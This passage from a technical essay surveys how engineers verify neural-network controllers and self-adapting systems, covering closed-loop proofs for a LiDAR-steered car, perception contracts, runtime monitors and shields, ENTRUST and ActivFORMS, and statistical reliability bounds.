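The result also covers only the chosen period. To prove safety for all time, engineers can look for an invariant called a barrier function. It assigns each state a number that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative at the start, and never rises as the system runs. For the taxiing aircraft, x² − 1 works because x keeps shrinking. Finding such a function for a large network is much harder. Several methods in the survey avoid this difficulty by training a simpler program, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network.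 The proof then covers the simpler program, so to benefit from it engineers have to either run that program instead of the network or use it to override the network's unsafe commands.

### A small car steered by LiDAR

Ivanov and colleagues tested how far closed-loop proofs extend to a real machine, using a small racing car with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser rays. They trained 16 networks on a model of the car in a hallway with right-angle turns. Twelve networks took 21 rays as input, two took 41 and two took 61. Each had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units and controlled only the steering, with the throttle held constant. The property to be proved was that the car, starting anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide, would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds.

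Of the tools they considered, only Verisig could represent the LiDAR model. To limit the approximation error, they divided the starting range into pieces at most half a centimetre wide. For the networks with 21 rays, each piece took Verisig about one to six hours on average. The network accounted for at most a fifth of that time. Most of the time went to the car and the LiDAR, because which wall a ray hit could depend on the car's exact position, and Verisig had to follow each possibility separately.

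Verisig proved the property for ten of the twelve networks with 21 rays and for neither of the two with 61. Ivanov and colleagues put the limit at around 40 rays, whereas a full scan from the car's LiDAR has 1,081. They based this limit on one network with 41 rays, and did not prove the property for the whole starting range because they stopped the verification of two of its 100 pieces after 24 hours without a result.

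They then used each of the twelve 21-ray networks to drive down a real hallway with the same dimensions, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unmodified. The published results include the two networks without proofs, so the table lists those two separately.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with a proof | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
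| Two without a proof | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

One network with a proof crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. When a laser ray bounces off a shiny surface, the LiDAR shows open space where there is a wall. The model didn't include these faults, so the proof's assumption about the environment was false. The same faults caused the crashes in the covered hallway, because the team couldn't eliminate every reflection.

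Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the hallway resembles the model. Most runs in the unmodified hallway were safe, but the networks with proofs did no better than the two without. The difficulty of verifying a network may have been a better indicator of safety than whether it had a proof. Three of the ten proofs needed smaller pieces, a sign that the steering was sensitive to small changes. Those three networks were safe in 12 of 30 runs in the unmodified hallway, compared with 52 of 70 for the other seven. However, the sample is small, and all three networks were trained with the same algorithm.

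The team reproduced similar crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the turn. However, they could not use the study's algorithms to train a network that coped with the missing rays. Adding the fault to the model would therefore have made the assumption more realistic but the safety property false.

### When the sensor is a camera

Researchers could use the hallway's walls to write a formula for each LiDAR ray, but nobody has a formula for which images show a pedestrian. In 2016, Seshia and colleagues listed formal specification and environment modelling among the five main challenges for verified AI, and cameras make both difficult. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the ways researchers have tried to avoid specifying images directly. The property of the whole system is often simple, such as an aircraft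 staying on the taxiway, but researchers lack a description of how the camera and network turn the aircraft's true position into an estimate.

Some researchers model the camera itself. One group calculates the image a simple camera would capture from each position in a scene made of triangles. Positions that produce identical images can share a calculation. The analysis took about an hour for the largest scenes tried, which had up to 800 triangle edges, and a model of a real street would need far more. A later method that handles sets of similar images together scales substantially better.

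Others train a generative network to produce plausible images for each position and join it to the controller. The combined network has only a few inputs, so existing closed-loop tools can analyse it. The guarantee covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover puddles on the taxiway if none of those images shows one.

A perception contract leaves out the images and limits the error in the estimate. In the taxiing example, suppose the estimate is wrong by d, which is at most 2 metres in either direction. The next offset is then 0.5x − 0.5d, so an aircraft within 2 metres of the line stays within 2 metres. This proof holds for every network that satisfies the contract, whatever its size. Engineers can also work backwards from the safety requirement. To keep the aircraft within 5 metres of the line, they can allow errors of up to 5 metres, and this limit becomes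 the requirement for the people who train the network.

Real contracts can allow larger errors in some states than in others. Researchers have used them to find ranges of lighting and sun angle in which an automated landing is safe. But Mitra and colleagues explain that methods for verifying networks can't prove that a network satisfies such a contract, because the contract compares the network's estimate with the aircraft's true position, and an image doesn't come with a formal statement of where the aircraft was. Engineers have to check the contract against images taken from known positions, so the safety proof is valid but one of its assumptions has only statistical support.

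Probabilistic models use similar data to estimate how likely each error is. Engineers count how often the network mistakes one state for another, put these frequencies into a model of the aircraft, and compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Some researchers add confidence intervals because the frequencies are estimates. The test images still have to represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate.

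These models can also miss errors that persist. Suppose 1% of estimates are badly wrong and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after three bad estimates in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that three given estimates are all bad is one in a million. But if low sun causes the errors and lasts for several seconds, the chance could be close to one in a hundred. Mitra and colleagues note that many techniques treat each image separately, and suggest modelling sequences of images as future work.

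They also report that the guarantees apply only in a narrow operating domain, and that much of the data comes from simulators because labelled real-world images are expensive. Existing techniques assume that training has finished, and how to transfer a proof from one version of a network to the next is an open question. Contracts ease this problem because a retrained network needs a new check against the contract but not a new proof about the aircraft. For a network that learns during operation, the check itself is difficult because the aircraft has no access to its true position and so can't determine whether the contract still holds.

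### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Specialists do not expect a complete proof for a realistic system soon. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports that participants at a March 2026 meeting agreed that full formal verification of realistic machine-learning pipelines "remains out of reach". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) instead recommends concentrating verification on components whose correct behaviour engineers can specify.

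Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) built *ScenicProver* to combine evidence about the parts of a system. Engineers divide the system into components and write a contract for each, stating what the component guarantees and under which assumptions. They can support a contract with a computer-checked proof, with tests in simulation, or by assuming a manufacturer's specification is true. The tool calculates what follows for the whole system and records which evidence supports each claim.

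One example is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser sensor's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow in the air. The camera system uses machine learning and has no guarantee. The car uses the median (middle) of the three estimates. If both guarantees apply, at most one estimate can fall outside the permitted error, so the median must be within it. Engineers then need to test only the conditions in which at least one guarantee does not apply.

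This approach can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose both guarantees apply in 80% of driving situations. If the system passes 300 independent tests drawn from the other 20%, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of those situations, or fewer than 0.2% of all situations. They would need about 1,500 tests of the whole system, without a failure, to reach the same figure. In two case studies, on simplified emergency braking and a drone, Vin and colleagues report that the approach gave stronger guarantees than whole-system testing with the same computing budget.

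The result is still a statistical claim about a simulated world. It depends on the simulator, the distribution of driving situations and the sensor manufacturers' guarantees, and it covers only runs of finite length. But the proof about the median is useful for adaptive systems because it holds whatever the camera system outputs, even after any update to the camera's network. Engineers would still have to repeat the tests that involve the camera after an update.

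### Controllers that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. The LiDAR car's networks learned this way, but their training ended before verification began. Most test problems that Landers and Doryab list are small, such as balancing a pole on a cart or playing Pong.

Some methods in their survey account for chance. One bounds the probability that a controller reaches a failure within a fixed number of steps, given how often its commands go wrong. Another learns a model of the physics from data, adds a margin based on the model's errors on separate data, and computes every state the model can reach. Even if that calculation is exhaustive, the claim that the real system stays within the margin is still statistical.

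In the NASA memorandum *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) divide the assumptions behind learning systems into those about the environment, the platform, the data and the algorithm. They warn that the failure of one assumption can cause others to fail. For example, a sensor may be accurate only within a certain temperature range. Outside that range it records bad data, and a controller that learns from the data may no longer settle on good behaviour.

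They most strongly criticize the assumption that data samples are independent and come from the same distribution. They call it "always invalid to some degree", because the data a system receives in operation rarely has the same distribution as its training data. They also question whether similar inputs always have similar outputs, since tiny changes to an image can alter its classification.

One example of a system with a learned component is a gearbox controller that learns when to change gear. It usually chooses the action with the highest expected reward but sometimes picks one at random to see whether it works better. A proof about the best action in each state therefore doesn't cover everything the controller does. Engineers can use an existing proof that the learning algorithm converges, meaning it eventually settles on the best actions. But that proof doesn't guarantee safety before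 then, and it holds only if the controller keeps trying every available action in every state. Those actions include gear changes that wreck the engine, unless the engineers make them unavailable.

Van Wesel and Goodloe agree with the view Sheldon and Mili reported, that static verification doesn't suit a controller that learns in operation. They conclude that verification has to happen while the system runs. But some requirements can be proved in advance, like the limit on the projected gain. Another example is that the system must never shift down from first gear, which a small program can enforce by blocking that command.

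The requirement that the engine never exceeds 6,000 revolutions per minute is harder to prove, because the proof also needs a model of the engine and car. If shifting down raises the engine speed by half, the program must block the shift whenever the true engine speed is above 4,000. The memorandum assumes that sensor readings are accurate to within 5%, so a true speed of 4,000 could appear as 3,800, and the program has to use 3,800 as its limit. Even then, the car might gain speed on a steep hill while the gears are changing. The memorandum assumes slopes of no more than 20%, so a proof would have to include a margin for the speed gained on a 20% slope.

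## Can checks during operation support a provable claim?

If engineers can't finish verifying a system before it starts to learn, they can run some of the checks during operation. A program can watch what the system does, verify each adaptation before the system makes it, or block actions that might take the system out of a set of states proved safe. These checks support quite different claims.

### Watching a run

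Runtime verification is the study of programs that check a running system against a specification. For the web service, a runtime monitor could time every request and report any that takes more than two seconds. If its clock is accurate, one report proves that the service violated the property. A month without reports proves that the service was fast enough during that month, but it proves nothing about the next day.

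A monitor can neither confirm nor refute some properties, however long it runs. One example is "every request eventually gets an answer". No finite record refutes this property, because a request that is still waiting may get its answer later. A record in which every request has had an answer doesn't confirm it either, because the next request may wait forever. If the property includes a deadline, one late answer refutes it, but still no finite record can confirm that it will always hold. A model checker can prove both versions because it checks every infinite run of the model.

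A monitor also depends on what someone has chosen to measure. One that relied on the racing car's LiDAR, which missed shiny walls, would have reported a clear path until the car crashed. Monitoring a single run cannot show how the system would have responded to other inputs.

Monitoring the assumptions of a proof is often more useful than monitoring the property itself. The proof about the web service assumed that the load rises by at most 40 requests per second in any minute. If a monitor records a rise of 60, the proof no longer applies, although customers may not have noticed anything yet. If the records show that every assumption held, the property held too. This is a provable claim about a running system, but it covers only the time up to the last check.

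### Verifying each change before making it

Suppose the web service's online learner wants to raise the trigger, the load per server at which the service adds another. Call it T. The original proof used T = 80. For other values, the first case of the proof needs Tn + 40 ≤ 100n, where n is the number of servers, and therefore

T ≤ 100 − 40/n

With two servers the limit is 80, so a program that checks this inequality rejects a proposed trigger of 90. With four servers the limit is 90, so the program accepts the same proposal. The service never removes a server, so the invariant holds from then on. Engineers who had to choose a single trigger before launch could not have set it above 80.

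Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) describe this advantage in general terms in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*. Many variables that could take any value during development have known values during operation, so a verifier has fewer states to explore. But the model has to keep matching the running system. If one of the four servers crashes and the model still includes it, the program accepts a trigger of 90 when only three servers are running. The load could then go from 270 to 310, which is more than three servers can handle.

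*Towards Practical Runtime Verification and Validation of Self-Adaptive Software Systems* (Tamura, Villegas and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding a verifier next to the planner in the feedback loop to check each adaptation plan. These checks are meant to keep the system in its viability zone, the set of states in which it meets its requirements. The zone can change during operation, for instance when a customer negotiates a faster response time.

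Tamura and colleagues give the example of an online shop that changes its software components to handle more customers on days such as Black Friday. The verifier can check that the new components fit together before the system installs them. But order processing can only be measured after the change, so the loop can detect a failure to process enough orders but cannot prevent it. They also warn that formal methods often take too much time and memory to run at every adaptation, and suggest using spare time to check the states the system is most likely to enter next.

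### ENTRUST and exact checks

Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, measured how long such checks take. They tested their method, ENTRUST, on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. For every 10 metres it travels, the vehicle should take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. It can switch sensors on and off and choose from 21 speeds, which gives 147 configurations.

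Part of the verification happens before deployment. The team modelled the monitor, analyser, planner and executor as state machines with clocks and checked them with the model checker UPPAAL. They proved, for example, that the controller never deadlocks and that it eventually carries out every plan. Checking a property typically took several minutes, and always less than 12. A virtual machine then runs the checked models directly, so no programmer has to translate them into code. This strengthens the link between model and code, but the virtual machine itself was tested, not proved correct.

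During operation, the controller uses a probabilistic model of the sensors. When a sensor speeds up or slows down, the controller enters the new rate in the model and runs another model checker, PRISM, on all 147 configurations. In one simulated run, a sensor slowed from four measurements a second to one. The controller replaced it with another sensor and set the vehicle's speed to 3.2 metres per second. If the vehicle had kept its old configuration, it would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres.

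The checks took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than two seconds for a prototype currency trading system with 64 configurations, in which the controller chose between two providers for each of six services. The time grows exponentially with the number of sensors or providers, and Calinescu and colleagues consider their implementation suitable for up to hundreds of configurations.

PRISM's check is exhaustive, so it supports a provable claim about the model with the latest rates. That claim is narrower than the requirement, which is for 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres, while the formula that PRISM checks concerns the expected, or average, number. If the number varied like a count of independent random events with an average of exactly 20, about 47% of the 10-metre stretches would have fewer than 20. The proof is also about a model that is partly an estimate, because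 the rates come from observations of the sensors.

The vehicle needs something safe to do while PRISM is running. If the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds, it has to reduce the vehicle's speed to zero. Before deployment, UPPAAL proved a weaker version of this requirement, that the controller eventually plans a speed of zero. The proved property has no deadline for the plan and doesn't cover the vehicle's actual speed. At five metres per second, the highest speed considered, the vehicle covers 10 metres in those two seconds and then still has to slow down.

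### ActivFORMS and statistical checks

An exhaustive check can be too slow even for a small network of sensors. In *ActivFORMS*, Weyns and Iftikhar (2018) worked with 15 battery-powered devices that monitor buildings at a university in Leuven. Every nine and a half minutes, a controller can change how strongly the devices transmit and which routes their messages take. On average, the network should lose no more than 10% of its messages while using as little energy as possible. The controller has eight minutes to check its 216 options.

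Weyns and Iftikhar compared exact model checking with statistical model checking, which estimates the result by simulating the model many times. In eight minutes, the exact method checked about eight of the 216 options. The statistical method usually checked all 216 and changed the network's settings in 37 seconds.

| Method | Average message loss | Energy used (coulombs) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum power, no adaptation | 2.6% | 17.2 |
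| Adaptation with exact checks | 6.1% | 13.3 |
| Adaptation with statistical checks | 4.9% | 12.5 |

The weaker method of verification led to the better network because it let the controller compare all the options, but each result is only a statistical claim. The estimates of message loss were meant to be within one percentage point of the model's true value, with 90% confidence. In one decision that Weyns and Iftikhar describe, the controller chose an option with an estimated loss of 9.5%. Within that margin, the true value could have been 10.5%, which is over the limit.

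The controller picks the option with the lowest energy use among those whose estimated message loss meets the limit, so it tends to favour options whose loss the simulations underestimated. If each of 216 estimates has a 10% chance of being off by more than a point, about 22 will be. The 90% confidence in a single estimate therefore doesn't apply to the option the controller picks.

With 25 devices there would be 7,776 options, and checking them would take about 26 minutes. Weyns and Iftikhar calculate that the controller could finish in six and a half minutes if it accepted errors of up to five percentage points. But then an option with an estimated loss of 9% might have an actual loss of 14%, so the controller would finish in time only by giving up most of the guarantee.

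Engineers can also change the feedback loop while the network is running. In one test, they added a limit on how late messages could arrive. They verified the updated models first, and the virtual machine waited until the old loop was idle before replacing it. This extends the proof to a change in the adaptation rules. However, people made the change, and the software that swapped the models had been tested but not proved correct.

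Weyns and Iftikhar acknowledge three limits to these guarantees. The proofs about the feedback loop cover only the behaviour that simplified stand-ins for the network triggered during verification. The estimates made during operation apply to the network only as far as the models match it. The method doesn't support properties that involve rare events, which ordinary simulations may never produce.

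### Perpetual assurances

Both methods treat verification as work that continues as long as the system runs. Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, call this "perpetual assurances", meaning that people and the system itself keep producing new evidence that it meets its requirements. They list ten requirements for this process. One is that the new evidence must be ready before the system does anything the old evidence didn't cover. Another is that the tools need evidence of their own, so engineers would have to certify a model checker for use during operation.

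They also warn of model drift, where the system adapts but its model doesn't. The web service that counted a crashed server is a simple example. The ten requirements specify what a solution must do but not how. ENTRUST handles the timing by falling back to a speed of zero, and it adds each new result to an assurance case, a kind of structured argument that some regulators ask for. Its evidence about the model checkers is their long record of use and the team's experience with them.

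### Blocking unsafe actions

A car may not have time to compare hundreds of options. An alternative is to prove in advance which states are safe and let the learner do anything that keeps the car within them.

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle at a steady 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. A monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 2 metres. If the obstacle is at least 42 metres away, the monitor lets the learner hold its speed until the next check. Otherwise it applies the brakes fully. A car allowed to continue is still at least 40 metres away at the next check, so it can always stop in time. The proof does not depend on how the learner works.

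A shield applies this idea to systems with a finite number of states. Engineers start with the set of all states in which nothing has gone wrong. They remove any state from which no action is certain to keep the system inside the set, whatever the environment does, and repeat this until no such states remain. For example, a car 30 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second hasn't crashed, but they remove that state because the car would crash even under full braking. The shield then allows an action only if every possible next state is in the remaining set. Restricting which tools a language model agent may call is a similar idea.

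A control barrier function does the same for continuous motion, and can intervene gradually. It builds on the barrier functions that prove a closed loop safe. For the car, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the maximum braking rate, and define

B = v²/(2b) − d

This is the stopping distance minus the distance left, so a positive B means that the car can no longer stop in time. If the car brakes at a rate u, then

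dB/dt = v(1 − u/b)

The safety rule is that B may rise only slowly when it is close to zero:

dB/dt ≤ −αB

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. When B is zero, it can't rise at all, so it never becomes positive.

With b = 5 and α = 0.5, a car travelling at 20 metres per second doesn't have to brake when it is 80 metres away. At 60 metres and the same speed, it has to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more, and at 40 metres it has to brake fully. A larger α leaves the learner unrestricted for longer but makes the eventual braking more abrupt. The proof assumes continuous control, so a program that acts every 0.1 seconds needs an extra margin, like the 2 metres in the simpler example.

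### Learning within a proved model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer present justified speculative control, which combines a set of actions proved safe in a model with a check on that model. They start with a computer-checked proof that any sequence of these actions is safe in a model of a car and its physics. From this model, a tool called ModelPlex produces two formulas, with proofs that they are correct. One determines which actions the proof permits, and the other tests whether the last observed movement fits the model.

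At each step, the controller follows this procedure:

1. compare the last movement with the model;
2. if it fits, let the learner choose only from the permitted actions;
3. if it doesn't fit, let the learner choose any action;
4. carry out the action and let the learner update itself from the result.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the environment behaves as the model describes, every state the learner reaches is safe, even during learning. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm because the restriction limits which actions are available, not how the learner chooses among them. The theorem also assumes that the learner can observe the whole state.

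The controller removes the restriction when the model turns out to be false, because the list of safe actions came from that model. If the road is slippery, for example, steering around an obstacle might be safer than braking, even if the proof permits only braking. The learner may find a better action, but nobody has proved that it will.

They tested the method on a simplified simulation of a car following another, starting from 12,848 different states. After 100,000 training steps, the controller trained with the restriction didn't crash from any of them, while a controller trained without it crashed from 10,492 (82%). The comparison exaggerates the method's advantage, because the unrestricted controller was still very poor after that training.

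The restricted controller was safe but rarely useful. From 12,375 states, or 96%, it fell so far behind that it lost the car in front. Fulton and Platzer write that their method caused fewer such failures than ordinary learning, but by their figures it caused far more, since the unrestricted controller fell behind from only 2,284 states. Some of the difference arises because a car that crashes can't also fall behind. The restricted controller did follow steadily from 473 states, compared with 72 for the unrestricted one.

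In another test, the simulation sometimes moved the cars closer together, which the model didn't allow for. When the chance of this was 5%, the restricted controller crashed from three to seven states, depending on how long it had trained. So a modest error in the model caused few crashes in this simulation, but the theorem no longer ruled them out.

### When the check comes too late

Now suppose that, as in the stop sign example, a wet road reduces the braking rate to 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 20 metres per second takes 50 metres, and with the 0.1-second check cycle the car needs 52. The monitor still uses the proved limit of 42. If the obstacle is exactly 42 metres away at one check, the monitor lets the car continue, and at the next check it brakes with 40 metres left. The car hits the obstacle at

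√(20² − 2 × 4 × 40) ≈ 9 metres per second

The proof is valid, but it is about a car with better brakes.

A test of the model would detect the problem after 0.1 seconds of full braking, when the speed should be 19.5 metres per second but is 19.6. By then the obstacle is 38 metres away and the car needs 48 metres to stop, so the detection comes 10 metres too late. Testing the brakes gently beforehand might not help, because a wet road can allow gentle braking and still limit hard braking.

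Engineers could assume the lower braking rate from the start. The monitor would then intervene at 52 metres on every road, 10 metres earlier than necessary on a dry one. To allow for ice as well, they might assume a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared. The limit would then be 202 metres, and the car would brake for obstacles that a human driver would hardly notice. Needless braking can be dangerous when another car is close behind, and a monitor that intervenes too often gives people a reason to turn it off.

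False alarms can suspend the safety guarantee in justified speculative control, whereas an ordinary monitor that is too cautious makes the car slow. ModelPlex can produce a cautious formula that rejects some movements that fit the model. The controller then treats the model as wrong and lets the learner choose any action.

The fallback must also be safe, which depends on the state in which it takes over. If a load falls off a lorry 30 metres ahead as the car starts to brake, full braking on a dry road still ends in a collision at 10 metres per second. Fulton and Platzer left such starting states out of their results because no action could prevent a crash. A proof about a real road would have to assume that nothing suddenly appears within the stopping distance.

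Other fallbacks have similar limits. An underwater vehicle that falls back to zero speed can still drift with the current. The trading system in the ENTRUST study skips an order when it can't find a suitable configuration in time. This prevents a trade based on old prices but may leave a customer holding currency they wanted to sell. The Leuven network falls back to transmitting at full power along every route, which loses few messages but drains the batteries faster.

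### Proving the monitor instead of the learner

Despite these problems, a small monitor is far easier to prove correct than the learner it limits. The braking monitor is one inequality with two measurements, and its proof takes a few lines. The same proof would hold for a learner with a billion weights, even after retraining. To prove the learner itself safe, a verifier would have to analyse all those weights and start again after every update.

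Recent results on verifiers indirectly support this view. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled every safety condition for small control tasks, while the winner left many problems about vision transformers unsolved. Half of the safety conditions for the control tasks were false, so engineers need to verify even a simple-looking condition before relying on it.

I think the argument is right about the proof but omits much of what a guarantee depends on. ENTRUST's also relies on two model checkers, a virtual machine and the code that connects them to the vehicle, which together are larger than a small monitor. Even the braking monitor relies on a measurement of the distance to the obstacle. If that measurement comes from a camera network that fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor computes that the road is clear and lets the car drive on.

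## How strong a claim can testing and statistics support?

Nobody can prove that a camera network recognises every pedestrian, so engineers have to estimate how often it fails. The strength of their claim depends on how many runs they can observe and whether the system stays the same throughout.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance is about 5% when np = 3, so after n runs without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. For the web service, 3,000 traffic patterns without a miss gave an upper limit of 0.1% on p.

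Some requirements are far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for civil airliners. They consider this reasonable because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. To support the claim by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. That is 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

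Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would take to produce one failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected time is ten billion hours. Testing ten copies at once, which they thought was usually the most anyone could afford, reduces this to about 114,000 years.

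The testing time depends on how often the system receives inputs. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system with the same reliability target received only one input a month, and each input took a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli's expected testing time would fall to 16 days. They warn that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

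Bayesian methods let engineers combine what they already know about a system with test results. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no opinion, and then sees t hours without a failure, should expect an even chance of another t hours without one. Prior knowledge makes a large difference only if it is already strong. In a simple case of their formula, someone first believes that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, they should raise that figure to only 1,001,000, so almost all of the final claim depends on their reasons for the original belief.

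Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the risk of assuming too much. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the software meets a target, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that this could make testing self-driving cars feasible if engineers already have fairly high confidence in the car.

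All these calculations are sensitive to the assumption of independence. A million miles of driving might consist of 10,000 trips of 100 miles each. If the weather and roads vary between trips but not within them, the record is closer to 10,000 independent observations than to a million. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to assessors who doubt that successive miles are independent. Its example is the claim that a car is as safe as an average human driver, defined as one failure in 100 million miles.

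### Statistical model checking

The controller of the sensor network in Leuven used statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from repeated simulations. By a result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the estimate is wrong by more than ε after n independent runs is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep this chance at or below δ, engineers need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The formula gives ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. The method's main advantage over an exhaustive search is that a model with a trillion states needs no more runs than a model with ten, although each run may take longer.

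However, reducing the error to a tenth of a percentage point takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.8 million. The formula is also a poor choice for rare failures. If all 18,445 runs succeed, its upper bound on the failure probability is still 1%, while the 3/n rule gives about 0.016%.

The Leuven network's controller chose the best-looking of 216 estimates, and engineers can use the same formula to correct for that selection. If they replace δ with δ/216, they can be 95% confident that all 216 estimates are within the margin at once, including whichever one the controller picks. Each option then needs 45,321 runs, about two and a half times as many as before.

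### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a limit on a measured quantity, such as the error of a sensor. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its use in autonomous systems. For the taxiing aircraft, the procedure could be as follows:

1. make K runs along the runway with accurate position measurements, and record the network's largest error in each run;
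2. sort these K errors from smallest to largest;
3. choose a failure probability δ and take the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, the limit is the 95th smallest error. If that is 1.6 metres, the largest error on the next run will be at most 1.6 metres with probability at least 95%. So, by the same argument as for errors of up to 2 metres, the aircraft stays within 1.6 metres of the centre line with at least the same probability, however complicated the network is.

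The reasoning depends on the 100 errors, old and new, being exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. Errors from independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. The method needs no other assumption about the network or the distribution of its errors.

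The 95% is an average over the new run and the 99 runs used to set the limit. A team might happen to make its 99 runs on easy days and set the limit too low. By the formula in the survey, about one team in 40 would set a limit that more than 10% of later runs exceed. Lindemann and colleagues describe a stricter version that controls this risk. With 1,000 runs, a team that wants 95% confidence in its own limit would use the 990th smallest error instead of the 951st.

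The guarantee is also an average over conditions. If 5% of runs take place in low sun, the network could exceed the limit on all of them and still satisfy the guarantee. Lindemann and colleagues note that a guarantee for each particular input is impossible without further assumptions.

Conformal prediction also needs many runs when failures must be rare. To get any finite limit with a failure probability of δ, engineers need at least (1 − δ)/δ runs. For example, they need 19 runs for a failure probability of 5%, and nearly a billion for one in a billion.

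### What an update does to the evidence

Suppose a system updates itself after every 1,000 runs and has completed a million runs without a failure. If it had never changed, the limit on its failure probability would be three in a million. But each version ran only 1,000 times, so the limit for a version chosen in advance is about three in a thousand.

Engineers can still say with 95% confidence that the average failure probability of the 1,000 versions was at most about three in a million. That bound would hold even if one version had a failure probability of 0.3% and the other 999 never failed. The average also excludes the version the system is about to start using, which has no runs yet. Conformal prediction has the same problem, because errors from different versions are not exchangeable.

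One remedy is to limit how often an update changes the system's decisions. If engineers can show that the old and new versions disagree on at most one input in 10,000, the update can raise the failure probability by at most 0.0001. They could estimate the rate of disagreement by running both versions on recorded inputs, without knowing which decisions are correct. But small increases add up over many updates, and an update that changes so few decisions may not be worth making.

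Software engineers have long had a similar problem with repairs, since every repair produces a new version. Reliability growth models use the times between past failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command and control system. By the 40th failure, engineers had tested the system for 22 times its average time to failure at that point. By the 130th, the ratio had risen to 70. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less.

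These models also usually assume that repairs succeed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be to run the program for a long time without a failure. An online learner's updates are even less reassuring, because they are not repairs of known faults.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence from earlier software versions is worth for systems that use machine learning. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied reliability growth models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's cars, during which the company updated the software. They checked how accurate each model's forecasts had been and used this to improve later ones, rather than trusting any single model. *Safety Case Templates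 for Autonomous Systems*, by contrast, requires evidence from the same version of the software. It considers data from earlier versions probably unusable for machine-learning components because engineers can't explain the models well enough.

The sceptical view seems safer for claims about rare accidents. A smooth trend in takeovers can help a company forecast next month's takeovers, but it can't rule out one bad update. Assessors can make stronger claims when they have a specific reason to believe that a change didn't make the system worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites methods that use such an assumption to apply evidence from before a change to the changed system, but the assumption also needs evidence.

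Engineers can also treat a whole period of adaptation as one test run. For example, they could simulate 300 independent years of operation, each starting from the launch version and including every update the system makes. If none of these years contains a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such years would contain one. This claim covers the learning process, so it still holds after the next update. But each year counts as only one observation, and the simulator has to produce realistic experience for the system to learn from.

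### Methods for changing conditions

The environment can change even when the system doesn't. Lindemann and colleagues describe three ways to adjust conformal prediction for such changes, each with a different tradeoff.

| Method | What engineers need to know | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | How far the new conditions can differ from the old | A tight limit, or any finite limit |
| Weighted | How much more or less common each kind of input has become | Protection if the relation between inputs and errors changes |
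| Adaptive | Whether each past prediction was correct | A guarantee for any particular run |

The robust method uses a larger limit to allow for a change in conditions. If the new conditions can alter the probability of any event by at most three percentage points, engineers need a limit that covers 98% of the old runs to be sure of covering 95% of the new ones. If the change can be five points, no finite limit is enough. Engineers also have to justify the three-point bound, which is difficult when they don't know what the future conditions will be.

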